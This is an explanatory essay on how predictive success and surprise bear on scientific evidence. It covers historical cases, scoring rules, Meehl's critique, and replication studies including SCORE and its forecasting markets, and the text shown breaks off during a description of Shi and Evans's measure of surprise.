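The bending of starlight, measured in 1919, was a novel prediction too, but not quite as risky as the story suggests. Newton's theory also allows light to bend near the Sun if gravity acts on light as it does on matter. The predicted bending is then about 0.87 arcseconds, half of Einstein's 1.75, so astronomers had to measure how much the light bent. An expedition to Sobral in Brazil got 1.98 from one telescope, and Eddington's expedition to the island of Principe got 1.61 with a much larger uncertainty. Taken alone, the Principe result is only about four times as probable under Einstein's value as under Newton's, so the strong evidence came from Sobral.

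A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to Newton's value, but the astronomers rejected this result because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. If they had rejected it only to rescue the prediction, the success would count for much less. Deborah Mayo defends them, arguing that the claim about the mirror had passed a good test. Robert Hudson has replied that there were reasons to doubt that claim. In 1979, astronomers measured the rejected plates again with modern equipment and got about 1.55, with a large uncertainty, which supports the decision to distrust the original figure.

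Mercury's excess motion was not temporally novel, since it had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. Whether Einstein used it is disputed. He certainly had it in mind, because in 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory against it and got only 18 arcseconds. But the final theory had no number that he could adjust to reach 43, so he did not need the observation in Worrall's sense. The long delay arguably makes the evidence better. Generations of astronomers had failed to explain Mercury's motion, whereas in 1919 nobody had had time to look for another explanation of the bending of starlight. We can be more confident that an outcome is improbable on rival hypotheses once their supporters have tried hard to explain it.

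### How much weight did scientists give to novelty?

The historian Stephen Brush examined how scientists had received several theories. He argued that they did not give results extra weight for being new when they judged the bending of starlight, Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space or the revival of the Big Bang theory. The one exception he found was Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. The table had gaps, and in 1871 Mendeleev described in detail three elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical until one of these elements, gallium, was discovered.

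Mendeleev's table already contained 62 elements, and the discoveries of gallium and then scandium, in 1879, brought the total to only 64. Maher argues that if predicted evidence counts no more than accommodated evidence, such a small addition can't explain why chemists became so much more confident about the third predicted element, germanium. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before anyone had found germanium. But he shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had arranged the elements in a similar way without making such bold predictions, so it is weaker evidence that the predictions persuaded chemists. Eric Scerri and Worrall also dispute Brush's account and think that the elements already in the table did more to persuade chemists. Mendeleev also made predictions that failed. Historians can't easily separate the effect of the surprising successes from that of the many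 facts already known.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, offers a reason why scientists may have been right not to prefer predictions. A scientist who has staked his reputation on a prediction has a motive to fake or trim the data to fit it, while one who has no hypothesis yet does not. Dellsén cites Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance implied a ratio of 3 to 1 between two kinds of pea. Mendel reported 3.01 to 1, and the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded in 1936 that someone had falsified most of the data.

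The advantage is usually small. Take the hypothesis whose probability rose from 10% to 69% after a surprising success. If faked data would leave it at 10%, its probability is 68% when we are 99% sure that the data are genuine, and 66% when we are 95% sure. Dellsén notes that the advantage practically disappears for someone who collected the data herself. He claims only that the advantage and the benefits of prediction are so hard to compare that scientists may reasonably treat them as equal, not that the advantage generally outweighs those benefits.

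People without scientific training are divided too. Strittmatter and colleagues described two doctors to 101 volunteers. One doctor diagnosed an invented disease from a patient's symptoms and correctly predicted which three of 20 tests would be positive. The other saw the test results before diagnosing a different disease. When explaining how probable they thought each diagnosis was, 29 volunteers favoured the doctor who had predicted, 13 favoured the other and 59 had no preference. Those who trusted the predictor often said that he must know the disease better, which is close to Maher's argument. Six of the 13 who preferred the other doctor suspected that the predictor had been trying to confirm a conclusion he had already reached.

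## Can a theory be judged by its record of successful predictions?

Bode's law gave roughly the right distances for Uranus and the asteroids before it failed for Neptune. Luck can produce one or two successes, even surprising ones, so people often ask how a theory has done over many predictions. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's ideas, made a record of successful new predictions his standard for good science.

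### Theories that keep finding new facts

When one prediction fails, scientists usually change an auxiliary assumption rather than drop the theory, which gives them a slightly different theory. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, therefore argued that we should judge whole series of theories. A series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact. It is also empirically progressive if scientists then find some of those facts. Lakatos called a series progressive if it passed both tests and degenerating if it didn't.

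The proposal that Newton's law holds and there is an extra planet beyond Uranus passed both tests, because astronomers could work out from it where to look and they found Neptune. The similar proposal of a planet called Vulcan passed only the first, because astronomers looked for Vulcan and never found it. The proposal that phlogiston has negative weight passed neither, because it gave chemists nothing new to look for.

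Lakatos had already made surprise part of this standard. He counted a fact as new only if earlier knowledge made it improbable or even impossible. So someone who moves from "swan A is white" to "all swans are white" makes no progress by finding that swan B is white too.

Lakatos also held that no experiment can refute a theory by itself. A theory is refuted only when a rival explains everything the old theory got right and makes new predictions, some of which prove correct. On this view, Mercury's orbit counted decisively against Newton's law only once general relativity was available. This protects young theories, which he said are usually "born refuted" because they inherit many of the old theory's problems.

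The drawback of Lakatos's standard is that it gives scientists an indefinite time to find a predicted fact, so an astronomer in 1880 could not have known whether Vulcan was a failed prediction or a few years from discovery. The standard is therefore more useful to historians than to anyone deciding what to fund next.

A record of predictions also guards against explanations made up afterwards, because someone who has already seen the data can nearly always find a story that fits. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* describes two common ways of doing this in psychology. In p-hacking, a researcher tries many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reports only that one. In HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", a researcher invents a hypothesis to fit the result and claims to have predicted it. Both are harder to hide if the researcher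 has publicly registered the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data.

Choi adds that we can learn how reliable a researcher's method is from its record of predictions, as in Maher's coin-tosser example, but only if the record includes the failures.

### Keeping score

Many predictions are probabilities, which a single event can't prove right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may still have been right about the chance. Meteorologists therefore use scoring rules, which penalize each forecast according to the probability announced and what happened.

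The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After a 70% forecast of rain, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of what happened, so for the same forecast it is log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits if it rains and log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits if it stays dry. Lower is better for both scores.

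Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. The table shows the average penalty she should expect for announcing various figures, under the squared rule and under a simpler rule that doesn't square the difference.

| Announced chance of rain | Unsquared difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
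| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.10 bits |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the simpler rule she does best by exaggerating and announcing 100%. The other two scoring rules are strictly proper, meaning that she does best by announcing what she believes.

The two proper rules penalize overconfidence differently. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if something a forecaster called impossible happens. That is harsh, but Bayes's theorem likewise gives a probability of zero to any hypothesis that ruled out what happened. In practice, a scientist who remembers that her auxiliary assumptions might be false will rarely give a probability of 0% or 100%.

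The logarithmic score is also directly connected to Bayes's theorem. If each prediction takes the earlier results into account, a theory's penalties add up to the surprisal of the whole record under that theory. The difference between two theories' totals gives the factor by which the record should change the odds between them. If one theory's total is 10 bits lower, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anyone who updates by Bayes's theorem therefore judges theories by their predictive record and their initial plausibility.

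### Sure things and baselines

A low penalty may mean only that the questions were easy. In a city where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every day gets an average Brier score of 0.09. In another city, where it rains on half of all days, a colleague correctly sorts the days into those with an 80% chance of rain and those with a 20% chance. His average is 0.16, which looks worse. But anyone who knew the climate could have matched her score by announcing the average rate every day. Doing the same in his city would have scored 0.25, so he improved on that baseline by 0.09.

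For a scientific theory, a sensible baseline is the probability that people would give the event without the theory. Suppose the scientific community gives an event a probability of 0.2 and a new theory gives it 0.9. If the event happens, the theory's lead over the community is

log₂(0.9/0.2) ≈ 2.2 bits

Suppose a theory assigns an event a probability of 0.9 and the community assigns it 0.2. If the event doesn't happen, the theory falls behind by 3 bits, because it assigned only 0.1 to the actual outcome and the community assigned 0.8. Had the community assigned the event 0.85, a successful prediction would have put the theory ahead by only 0.08 bits.

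The most a theory can gain from one event is the event's surprisal for the community, here 2.3 bits, and it gains that much only if it was certain of the event. So a theory can build up a lead quickly only by predicting things that other people find surprising, and under this scoring the two standards favor the same kind of record. Under both, surprise alone isn't enough, because a theory that also gave the event a probability of 0.2 would have gained nothing.

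### Are predictions overrated?

In *Predictions are overrated*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder called prediction "a crude and error-prone criterion" for scientific worth. Her examples include the share-price swindler and her supervisor's joke that whenever you predict something you should also predict the opposite, so that you can never be wrong.

Proper scoring deals with both problems. Predicting a thing and its opposite amounts to giving each a probability of 50%, which scores no better than a coin toss. The swindler who started with 8,000 people sent 14,000 letters over three weeks, and half of them were wrong. His victims are impressed because they see only a selected part of his record.

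Her second objection is that how well a theory describes nature doesn't depend on when somebody did the calculation. If physicists had all their present observations and someone first proposed general relativity tomorrow, she told a reader, it would be "entirely insane" to reject it for explaining known data. She adds that new data can lead scientists to remove an assumption as well as to add one. When Paul Dirac's equations for the electron implied a similar particle with positive charge, he identified it with the proton and had to assume that the large difference in mass somehow didn't matter. The discovery of the positron let him drop that assumption.

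As the previous section showed, the order of theory and evidence matters much less than many people think. But the disagreement is partly about what "prediction" means. Lakatos, whom Hossenfelder blames along with Popper, wrote that he used the word in a wide sense that includes statements about facts already known. SelfAwarePatterns' *Predictions and retrodictions* (2020), a blogger's reply to Hossenfelder, argues that we can only tell whether a theory fits existing data by working out what it implies and checking, which most people would also call testing a prediction.

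Hossenfelder would judge a theory by its explanatory power, meaning how much data it fits with how few assumptions. She uses this standard against string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces of nature. String theorists say it deserves as much credit as general relativity because it implies general relativity. She accepts the reasoning but says string theory implies a ten-dimensional version of general relativity with many extra features that conflict with observation, and that string theorists need more assumptions to remove them.

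Explanatory power is hard to measure, though. SelfAwarePatterns points out that counting assumptions would favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Critics of that interpretation object to its consequences rather than to the number of its assumptions. Hossenfelder says that statistical tools can settle how many extra assumptions a better fit justifies. One such tool, Akaike's score, is designed to estimate how well a curve will predict new data, so her alternative may be closer to prediction than it sounds.

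She also thinks that people have judged epidemic models unfairly, because nobody can predict the number of cases without predicting what politicians will do. That is a good objection to scoring such a model on its raw forecasts. But a prediction always depends on conditions, which here include the measures a government takes. Modellers can rerun the model with the measures that governments actually took and score that prediction instead.

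### Predictions that are too easy

The psychologist Paul Meehl once read a thorough and fair review of the research on a friend's theory and could not tell whether the evidence supported or refuted it. Meehl (1990) concluded in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that his confusion was the rational response.

Theories in physics often predict a number, so a more precise experiment makes them harder to confirm. The theories that worried Meehl predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two traits will be related. Researchers count the prediction as a success if they reject the hypothesis of no difference. Since two groups of people are hardly ever exactly alike, a more precise experiment makes such a theory easier to confirm.

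Suppose that two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on some test, and that a worthless theory has a 50% chance of predicting the right direction. The theory's chance of a significant result in the direction it predicted is about 5% with 20 people in each group and about 50% with 1,000. A rival theory wrongly predicts a difference of half a standard deviation. It has an 84% chance of surviving a test of that prediction with 20 people in each group, and almost no chance with 1,000.

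Meehl wanted predictions to carry "theoretical risk", meaning that the predicted observation should be improbable without the theory. Under the logarithmic score, predicting a direction at even odds can score at most 1 bit, while predicting a number from 100 equally likely values can score up to 6.6 bits.

Meehl also thought that we learn little from failed predictions in these fields. In one of his examples, a researcher wants to know whether anxiety affects introverts' and extraverts' need for company differently. To make students anxious, she tells them that they have failed an exam, then judges their need for company from stories they make up about pictures. If the prediction fails, the stories may be a poor measure. The grade may also not make the students anxious, since an excellent student may disbelieve it and get angry, and a weak student may have expected it. Meehl listed ten such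 complications. About half make good theories look bad, and most of the rest make bad theories look good. He thought that counting successes and failures could not show how close a theory was to the truth, because nobody knows how large the effect of each complication is.

He was writing about explanatory theories in clinical, counselling, personality and social psychology. He exempted practical questions, such as whether a certain response to an inkblot test predicts suicide, for which a record of predictions is what we need.

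A close fit can also be an easy success. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler criticised colleagues for trusting theories that matched the data closely after someone had adjusted the theories' constants. They argued that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was plausible. If 100 results are equally plausible and the theory could have fitted all of them, its success counts for nothing. If it could have fitted only 50, its success counts for 1 bit, and if only five, 4.3 bits.

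Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits to data that had led to clear progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* argues that the three from psychology were flawed, and that in the other three, including Kepler's, anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory.

A theory's flexibility is hard to measure. In 2015 other psychologists proposed measuring it by the share of all possible data patterns that a model can produce, but in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (2017), Evans, Howard and colleagues rejected that measure as unreliable.

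### How often do published predictions succeed?

If psychologists' predictions were risky, many of them would fail. To test this, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. For each paper, they checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis.

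They did not match their ordinary papers to the Registered Reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, as similar in topic as possible, and counted every hypothesis. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, compared ten Registered Reports with 59 ordinary papers in sport and exercise science.

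| Share of hypotheses supported | Registered Reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first hypothesis only | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology and health, all hypotheses, average per paper | 46% | 78% |
| Sport science, first hypothesis only | 70% | 86% |
| Sport science, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% |

The second row includes partly supported hypotheses. If only fully supported ones are counted, the averages are 35% and 62%. The gap is smaller in the matched comparison than in the first, perhaps partly because the matched comparison counts every hypothesis. The 16-point gap in sport science could be due to chance, since it is based on only ten Registered Reports.

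Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, or for repeating other people's experiments, so the format may not have caused the whole difference. But 96% is hard to believe as an honest success rate. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting each effect. Choi cites Scheel and colleagues, who make the same argument, and evidence that psychology studies come nowhere near that. More likely, many failures went unpublished or were turned into successes through p-hacking and HARKing.

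Parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy, makes a useful comparison because most scientists think its hypotheses are false. *Study preregistration* found that results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in registered experiments and 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered ones. If the effects don't exist, almost all of that 47% reflects how researchers analysed and reported their experiments.

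The figures also depend on how people count. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of sports science journals, the results supported the hypothesis in only 55.5% of the 1,206 articles that had a hypothesis, far below the rates for ordinary papers in the table. Registration doesn't always help, either. Choi reports that researchers often depart from their registered plans, and that one comparison found no evidence that registration without a journal's advance promise to publish prevents p-hacking or HARKing. Like the swindler's victims, a reader of an ordinary journal needs the whole record before counting successes in a theory's favour.

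### Learning as better prediction

Scoring rules also show that learning from an experiment and becoming a better predictor are the same thing, measured in the same unit. A person's beliefs about which hypothesis is true are a kind of forecast, so we can score them.

1. Before the experiment, she gives the true hypothesis h the probability P(h), so her penalty would be log₂(1/P(h)).
2. After the result x, she gives it P(h | x), so her penalty would be log₂(1/P(h | x)).
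3. The improvement is the difference, log₂[P(h | x)/P(h)].
4. Her average improvement over the hypotheses is the information gain from x, and the average of that over the possible results is the expected information gain.

In the earlier test of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.47 bits before the result is known. It falls to 0.15 bits if the prediction succeeds, which happens 92% of the time, and to zero if it fails. The average after the test is 0.14 bits, so the expected improvement is 0.33 bits, which equals the expected information gain.

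The first test also helps her predict observations. Its result lowers her expected penalty for predicting a second test of the same kind by 0.23 bits, from 0.40 to 0.17. If she carries on testing, the total advantage of having seen the first result approaches 0.33 bits. So a surprising result, like a successful theory, is valuable because it leads to better predictions. But these figures are averages calculated from her own probabilities, and if the true hypothesis isn't on her list, the result may make her predictions worse.

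Gross and Bergstrom define the value of a result as the amount by which an observer thinks it has improved her forecast, and allow it to be measured with any strictly proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the value is the square of the change in probability. The success in this test is worth 0.006 and the failure 0.81, so the failure counts for over 130 times as much. Under the logarithmic score it counts for nearly 50 times as much, so how much more we learn from a failure than from a success depends partly on which rule we choose.

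### Explanation and understanding

Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses because eclipses repeat in a cycle of about 18 years. Judged by their predictions, they would have scored well without knowing that the Moon was passing through the Earth's shadow. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, notes that deep neural networks, computer models that learn patterns from large amounts of data, have revived the old debate about whether explanation or prediction matters more. Gross and Bergstrom accept that accurate prediction isn't the only aim a scientist might have.

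Some understanding improves prediction when conditions change. A researcher who knows that white fur protects hares by matching the snow can predict that it will stop protecting them when the snow melts, unlike one who has only counted hares in winter. Judging theories by a wide enough set of predictions would therefore favor the better explanation.

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, argued that the ability to predict should play only a minor part in judging an explanation. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* replies that this view contradicts centuries of scientific practice, and that he was defending simulations against a criticism that didn't threaten them.

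The reply is right that explanations usually have consequences somebody can check. If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, there ought to be a crater of the right age, and geologists found one in Mexico. But the possibility of such a check doesn't explain why people wanted to know what killed the dinosaurs. When a reader doubted the use of theories that don't make predictions, Hossenfelder replied that people simply want to know how they and the world came into being.

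## Can a surprising result be uninformative or false?

Surprising results are valuable when they lead to better predictions, but many don't. An outcome can be impossible to predict because it is noise. A claim can be surprising because it is false. And a finding can surprise one group of readers only because they don't know what another group has known for years.

### Noise

Someone who is sure that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and learns nothing about the coin by watching the toss. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, tested whether people distinguish unpredictable observations from informative ones when they choose what to find out.

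Volunteers played a game like Battleships, on a grid of 100 squares that hid three coloured ships. A player uncovered squares one at a time and then coloured in the rest of the ships from what she had learned. Each square she uncovered took 20 cents off a possible bonus of $5, and each mistake in the colouring took off $2. Where two ships touched, interference made the squares along the border give a wrong result half of the time.

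Suppose a player already knows that a certain square belongs to the red ship and touches the blue one. If she uncovers it, it will show red half of the time and otherwise one of three equally likely wrong answers. The entropy of that outcome is 1.79 bits, but she would learn nothing about the ships. Another square, away from any border, is equally likely to be red or empty. The entropy of its outcome is only 1 bit, but she would learn one full bit about the ships.

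Markant and Gureckis worked out which rule best described the choices of each of 43 players over 30 games:

- 9 chose the squares with the highest expected information gain.
- 11 chose the squares whose displayed answer was hardest to predict, including the unpredictability due to interference.
- 16 chose the squares whose true colour they were least sure of, and ignored interference.
- 7 chose squares that probably contained part of a ship.

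Of the 43 players, 27 (63%) chose by how uncertain they were about the answer rather than by how much they would learn. But only 11 of these were drawn to noise itself, and they earned smaller bonuses than the 9 who followed information. The other 16 earned about as much as the 9, perhaps because interference was too rare to reduce their bonuses much. Entropic Thoughts' *Confusing Uncertainty For Information*, a blog post about the experiment, therefore goes too far in concluding that people tend to choose an option because it is noisy. The post still gives a useful example, in which a software company that wants to know which of two versions its customers prefer can survey them or compare their subscription histories. The survey is probably noisier, because the answers also depend on things that have little to do with what customers will pay for.

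A result can also be surprising because nobody expected the method to work. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* argues that this is the usual case in that field. Most people already believe the theory, and reviewers are impressed that the experimenter got an effect from such an unlikely procedure. The surprise then concerns an auxiliary assumption about the method, and the result can do little to make the theory more probable. The paper gives no count to show that such cases are usual, and instead invites readers to check the latest issue of their favourite journal.

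Some surprises come from failing to think something through. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that anyone surprised by the result of a proof has not yet understood it. Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, made a similar point about computer simulations. A simulation can surprise its builder, but its behaviour always follows from the rules the builder gave it, whereas an experiment can produce something that no existing theory explains.

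French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, reply that surprises from pure reasoning can be just as disruptive. They cite Galileo's argument against Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster. If Aristotle were right, a light ball tied to a heavy one should make the pair fall faster than the heavy ball alone, because the pair weighs more, but also more slowly, because the light ball should hold the heavy one back. Galileo had no new observation, but he gave Aristotle's followers a good reason to change their minds. So a surprise can still be valuable when it reveals only the limits of someone's reasoning.

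### Unlikely claims

Well-informed people are surprised by claims they thought unlikely beforehand, and such claims are more often false. The effect is large even when researchers do everything right.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses. If a hypothesis is true, its test has an 80% chance of giving a positive result (the test's power). If it is false, the chance is 5%.

| Prior | True hypotheses with a positive result | False hypotheses with a positive result | Share of positive results that are true |
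|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows, since a positive result always multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05). In the last row, though, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a positive result raises them only to 16 to 99, and about six out of seven positive results are false.

Bad research practice does proportionally more damage to less likely claims. If researchers try several analyses and report the best one, their false-positive rate might rise from 5% to 30%. The share of positive results that are true would then fall from 94% to 73% in the first row, from 64% to 23% in the second, and from 14% to under 3% in the third.

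Scientists should retest unlikely claims rather than ignore them. For a claim with a prior probability of 0.01, a second independent positive result raises the probability to 72%, and a third raises it to 98%. In 1953, for example, the geochemist Clair Patterson announced that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, 1.2 billion years more than earlier estimates (The New York Times, 2026). He later recalled that very able critics had worked hard to prove him wrong, but his figure stood.

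The same article describes a claim that is still unsettled. Archaeologists dated Monte Verde, a hunting camp in Chile found in 1976, to about 14,500 years ago, which made it much older than any other known trace of people in the Americas. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team checked the date. In March 2026 the team reported that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original team disputes the new dates.

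### Do surprising findings hold up?

The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported the first large test of reproducibility in psychology. The group's 270 members repeated 100 studies published in three leading journals in 2008. They used the original materials where possible, asked the original researchers to comment on each plan, and registered the plans publicly before starting.

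Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as first reported, about 89 of the replications should have found them, but only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, measured as a correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications. The replicators themselves judged that 39 of the 100 studies had replicated.

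Members of the project also rated how surprising each original finding was. The more surprising findings replicated less often, which fits the arithmetic above, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). The strength of the original evidence predicted replication slightly better. Success had a correlation of −0.33 with the original p-value, which is lower when the evidence is stronger, and 0.30 with the original effect size.

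Dougherty and Horne (2022) reanalysed the same ratings in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*. They estimated that each extra point of rated surprise roughly halved the odds of a successful replication, but the data did not clearly favour either an effect of surprise or no effect. A hundred studies are too few to settle the question. It is also unsettled outside psychology, and *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* lists the link between surprise and replication among findings from other fields that may or may not apply to cancer research.

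The largest recent project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The US defence research agency DARPA paid for it, 865 researchers took part, and the main results came out in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Most of the replications were large, and the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

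With each paper counted equally, 49% replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result with the same pattern as the old one. In another 10% the new result was significant but had the opposite pattern. The median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues had chosen only positive results, and effects that reached significance partly by luck tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. They also applied 12 other measures of success, and the rates ranged from 29% to 75%, so "about half" is a fair but imprecise summary.

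A replication does not prove a claim true or false. The new study may miss a real effect or differ from the old one in some way that matters, and two studies that agree may share the same flaw. Another team in SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts working independently. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% were inconclusive or showed no effect, and 2% showed the opposite effect. A striking result can therefore depend on which of several reasonable analyses the researchers chose.

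Tyner and colleagues did not test whether surprising claims did worse than others, but they do discuss how often findings should replicate. They write that nobody knows the best rate, because researchers who take risks on unlikely possibilities will follow many false leads and occasionally find something big. In the table above, researchers who tested only hypotheses with a prior of 0.5 would publish few errors but also few surprises. Tyner and colleagues see the problem as overconfidence, which occurs when readers treat a published claim with a 14% chance of being true as though the chance were 94%.

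### Can scientists tell which findings will fail?

When experts find a result hard to believe, their disbelief might come from prejudice or knowledge. Studies that ask researchers to predict whether results will replicate can help distinguish the two.

SCORE used two methods to forecast whether papers would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to the outcomes of replications, and each asset's price served as a forecast. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and an algorithm combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks some of them against 37 replications. Given one paper that replicated and one that did not, each method rated the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The markets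 classified 73% of the papers checked correctly and the groups 68%. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, which match the best of several scoring methods, while Mody and colleagues report medians.

Other studies have found some forecasting skill, but not always as much. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. For a simple survey it was 0.26, which could easily have been chance in a sample of that size. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one. Experience may matter less than one would think. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), which concerned research done in a hurry during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that both beginners and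 more experienced forecasters did better than chance, with no significant difference between the two groups.

Machines have been worse than people at predicting which results will replicate, although they are improving. None of three automated systems in SCORE predicted replications consistently well. A later competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gave teams data on past replications and asked them to estimate how likely new claims were to replicate. In the first round, no model beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the second, nearly all did, and the typical model could tell a claim that replicated from one that didn't 66% of the time, up from 53%.

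Researchers' expectations therefore help predict which findings are true, so the disbelief of well-informed readers is a reason for caution, though not a strong one. Forecasters can also look at sample sizes and p-values, so their success does not come only from judging plausibility. They are also wrong about a quarter of the time or more, so some findings they doubt will turn out to be right.

### Writing for the people who will be surprised

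Evans, Petroff and King argued in an essay in *Science* that the best papers change the most minds. They accept that unlikely claims need more evidence, but they think most papers are too cautious. Researchers write confirmations for their own subfield, because reviewers come from it, and few readers learn anything. Evans and colleagues want researchers to look for an equally relevant audience that expects something else, and then to state what those readers expected, what the evidence shows and how their understanding should change.

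Evans and colleagues treat the choice of audience as part of scientific inference, not salesmanship. They think it needs a theory, as missing data did. Statisticians once filled the gaps in a survey with averages, or dropped the people who had not answered, and only later developed a proper theory of how the gaps affect conclusions. Evans and colleagues would build explicit models of what each field expects, starting with large language models trained on its literature and correcting them against surveys of scientists, citations and data.

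Their philosophical source is Charles Sanders Peirce, who used the name "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising observation to a new rule that would explain it. They therefore object to HARKing, which hides that the result was a surprise. They want researchers to say openly that a result was unexpected and collect more data to check it. Andrew Gelman similarly complained of researchers who call the same result both predicted and surprising.

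Evans and colleagues also argue that surprise can be a sign of truth, drawing on a 2017 study of questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 60% of a crowd answer yes, but the crowd predicts that 75% will. "No" is more popular than expected, at 40% instead of 25%. The answer that does better than expected tends to be right, because people who know the truth also know that most others don't.

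The comparison with scientific papers is loose because the method needs both answers and forecasts from the same crowd, while a paper provides only its authors' answer. Authors will expect to surprise their readers when they know something the readers don't, but also when their result is a false positive.

Evans and colleagues themselves consider the objection that researchers could pick findings because they surprise someone, and pick audiences because they are easy to surprise. They answer that the strength of a claim to surprise must match the strength and breadth of the evidence. The best support comes from what William Whewell called consilience, when independent lines of evidence from different kinds of phenomena lead to the same conclusion. Evans and colleagues also expect authors to stake their reputations on the claim.

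Probability theory supports this safeguard. Suppose three readers with different priors for the same hypothesis see positive results from the tests described above.

| Reader's prior | Surprisal of the first positive result | Information gain from that result | Information gain from three independent positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 bits | 0.7 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.0 bits | 1.2 bits | 3.3 bits |
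| 0.01 | 4.1 bits | 0.4 bits | 6.3 bits |

The reader who is most surprised by a result learns the least from one study, because she rightly suspects an error, but the most from three. Seeking out the most sceptical audience is therefore a poor choice for a researcher with one ordinary study, even if the aim is to change minds, but a good one for a researcher with strong evidence. The three studies have to be independent, because if they share a flaw, the second and third add much less.

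But the safeguard relies on authors to judge their own evidence, and they gain from overrating it. Dougherty and Horne found signs that the system already gets this wrong. Journals whose papers get more citations publish slightly more surprising findings with slightly weaker statistical evidence, although less likely claims should have stronger evidence.

The safeguard also doesn't help researchers decide whose surprise matters. Physicists would be astonished by an object travelling faster than light, with very good reason. Readers in a distant field may be surprised only because they haven't heard something that specialists take for granted. Telling them is useful and may teach them a lot, but it isn't a discovery.

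### Do surprising papers have more influence?

Evans and colleagues support their case with evidence that the most surprising papers are about five times as likely as others to become "massive hits". The figure comes from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), an analysis of about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents.

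Shi and Evans measured surprise in several steps:

1. They described each paper by its keywords, which they called its contents, and by the journals it cited, which they called its contexts.
2. For each year, they built a model of which keywords, and which journals, were likely to appear together next.
3. They scored each new paper by the surprisal of its combination. A paper that cites only journals that usually appear together scores low.
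4. They defined a hit as a paper among the 10% with the most citations from its year.

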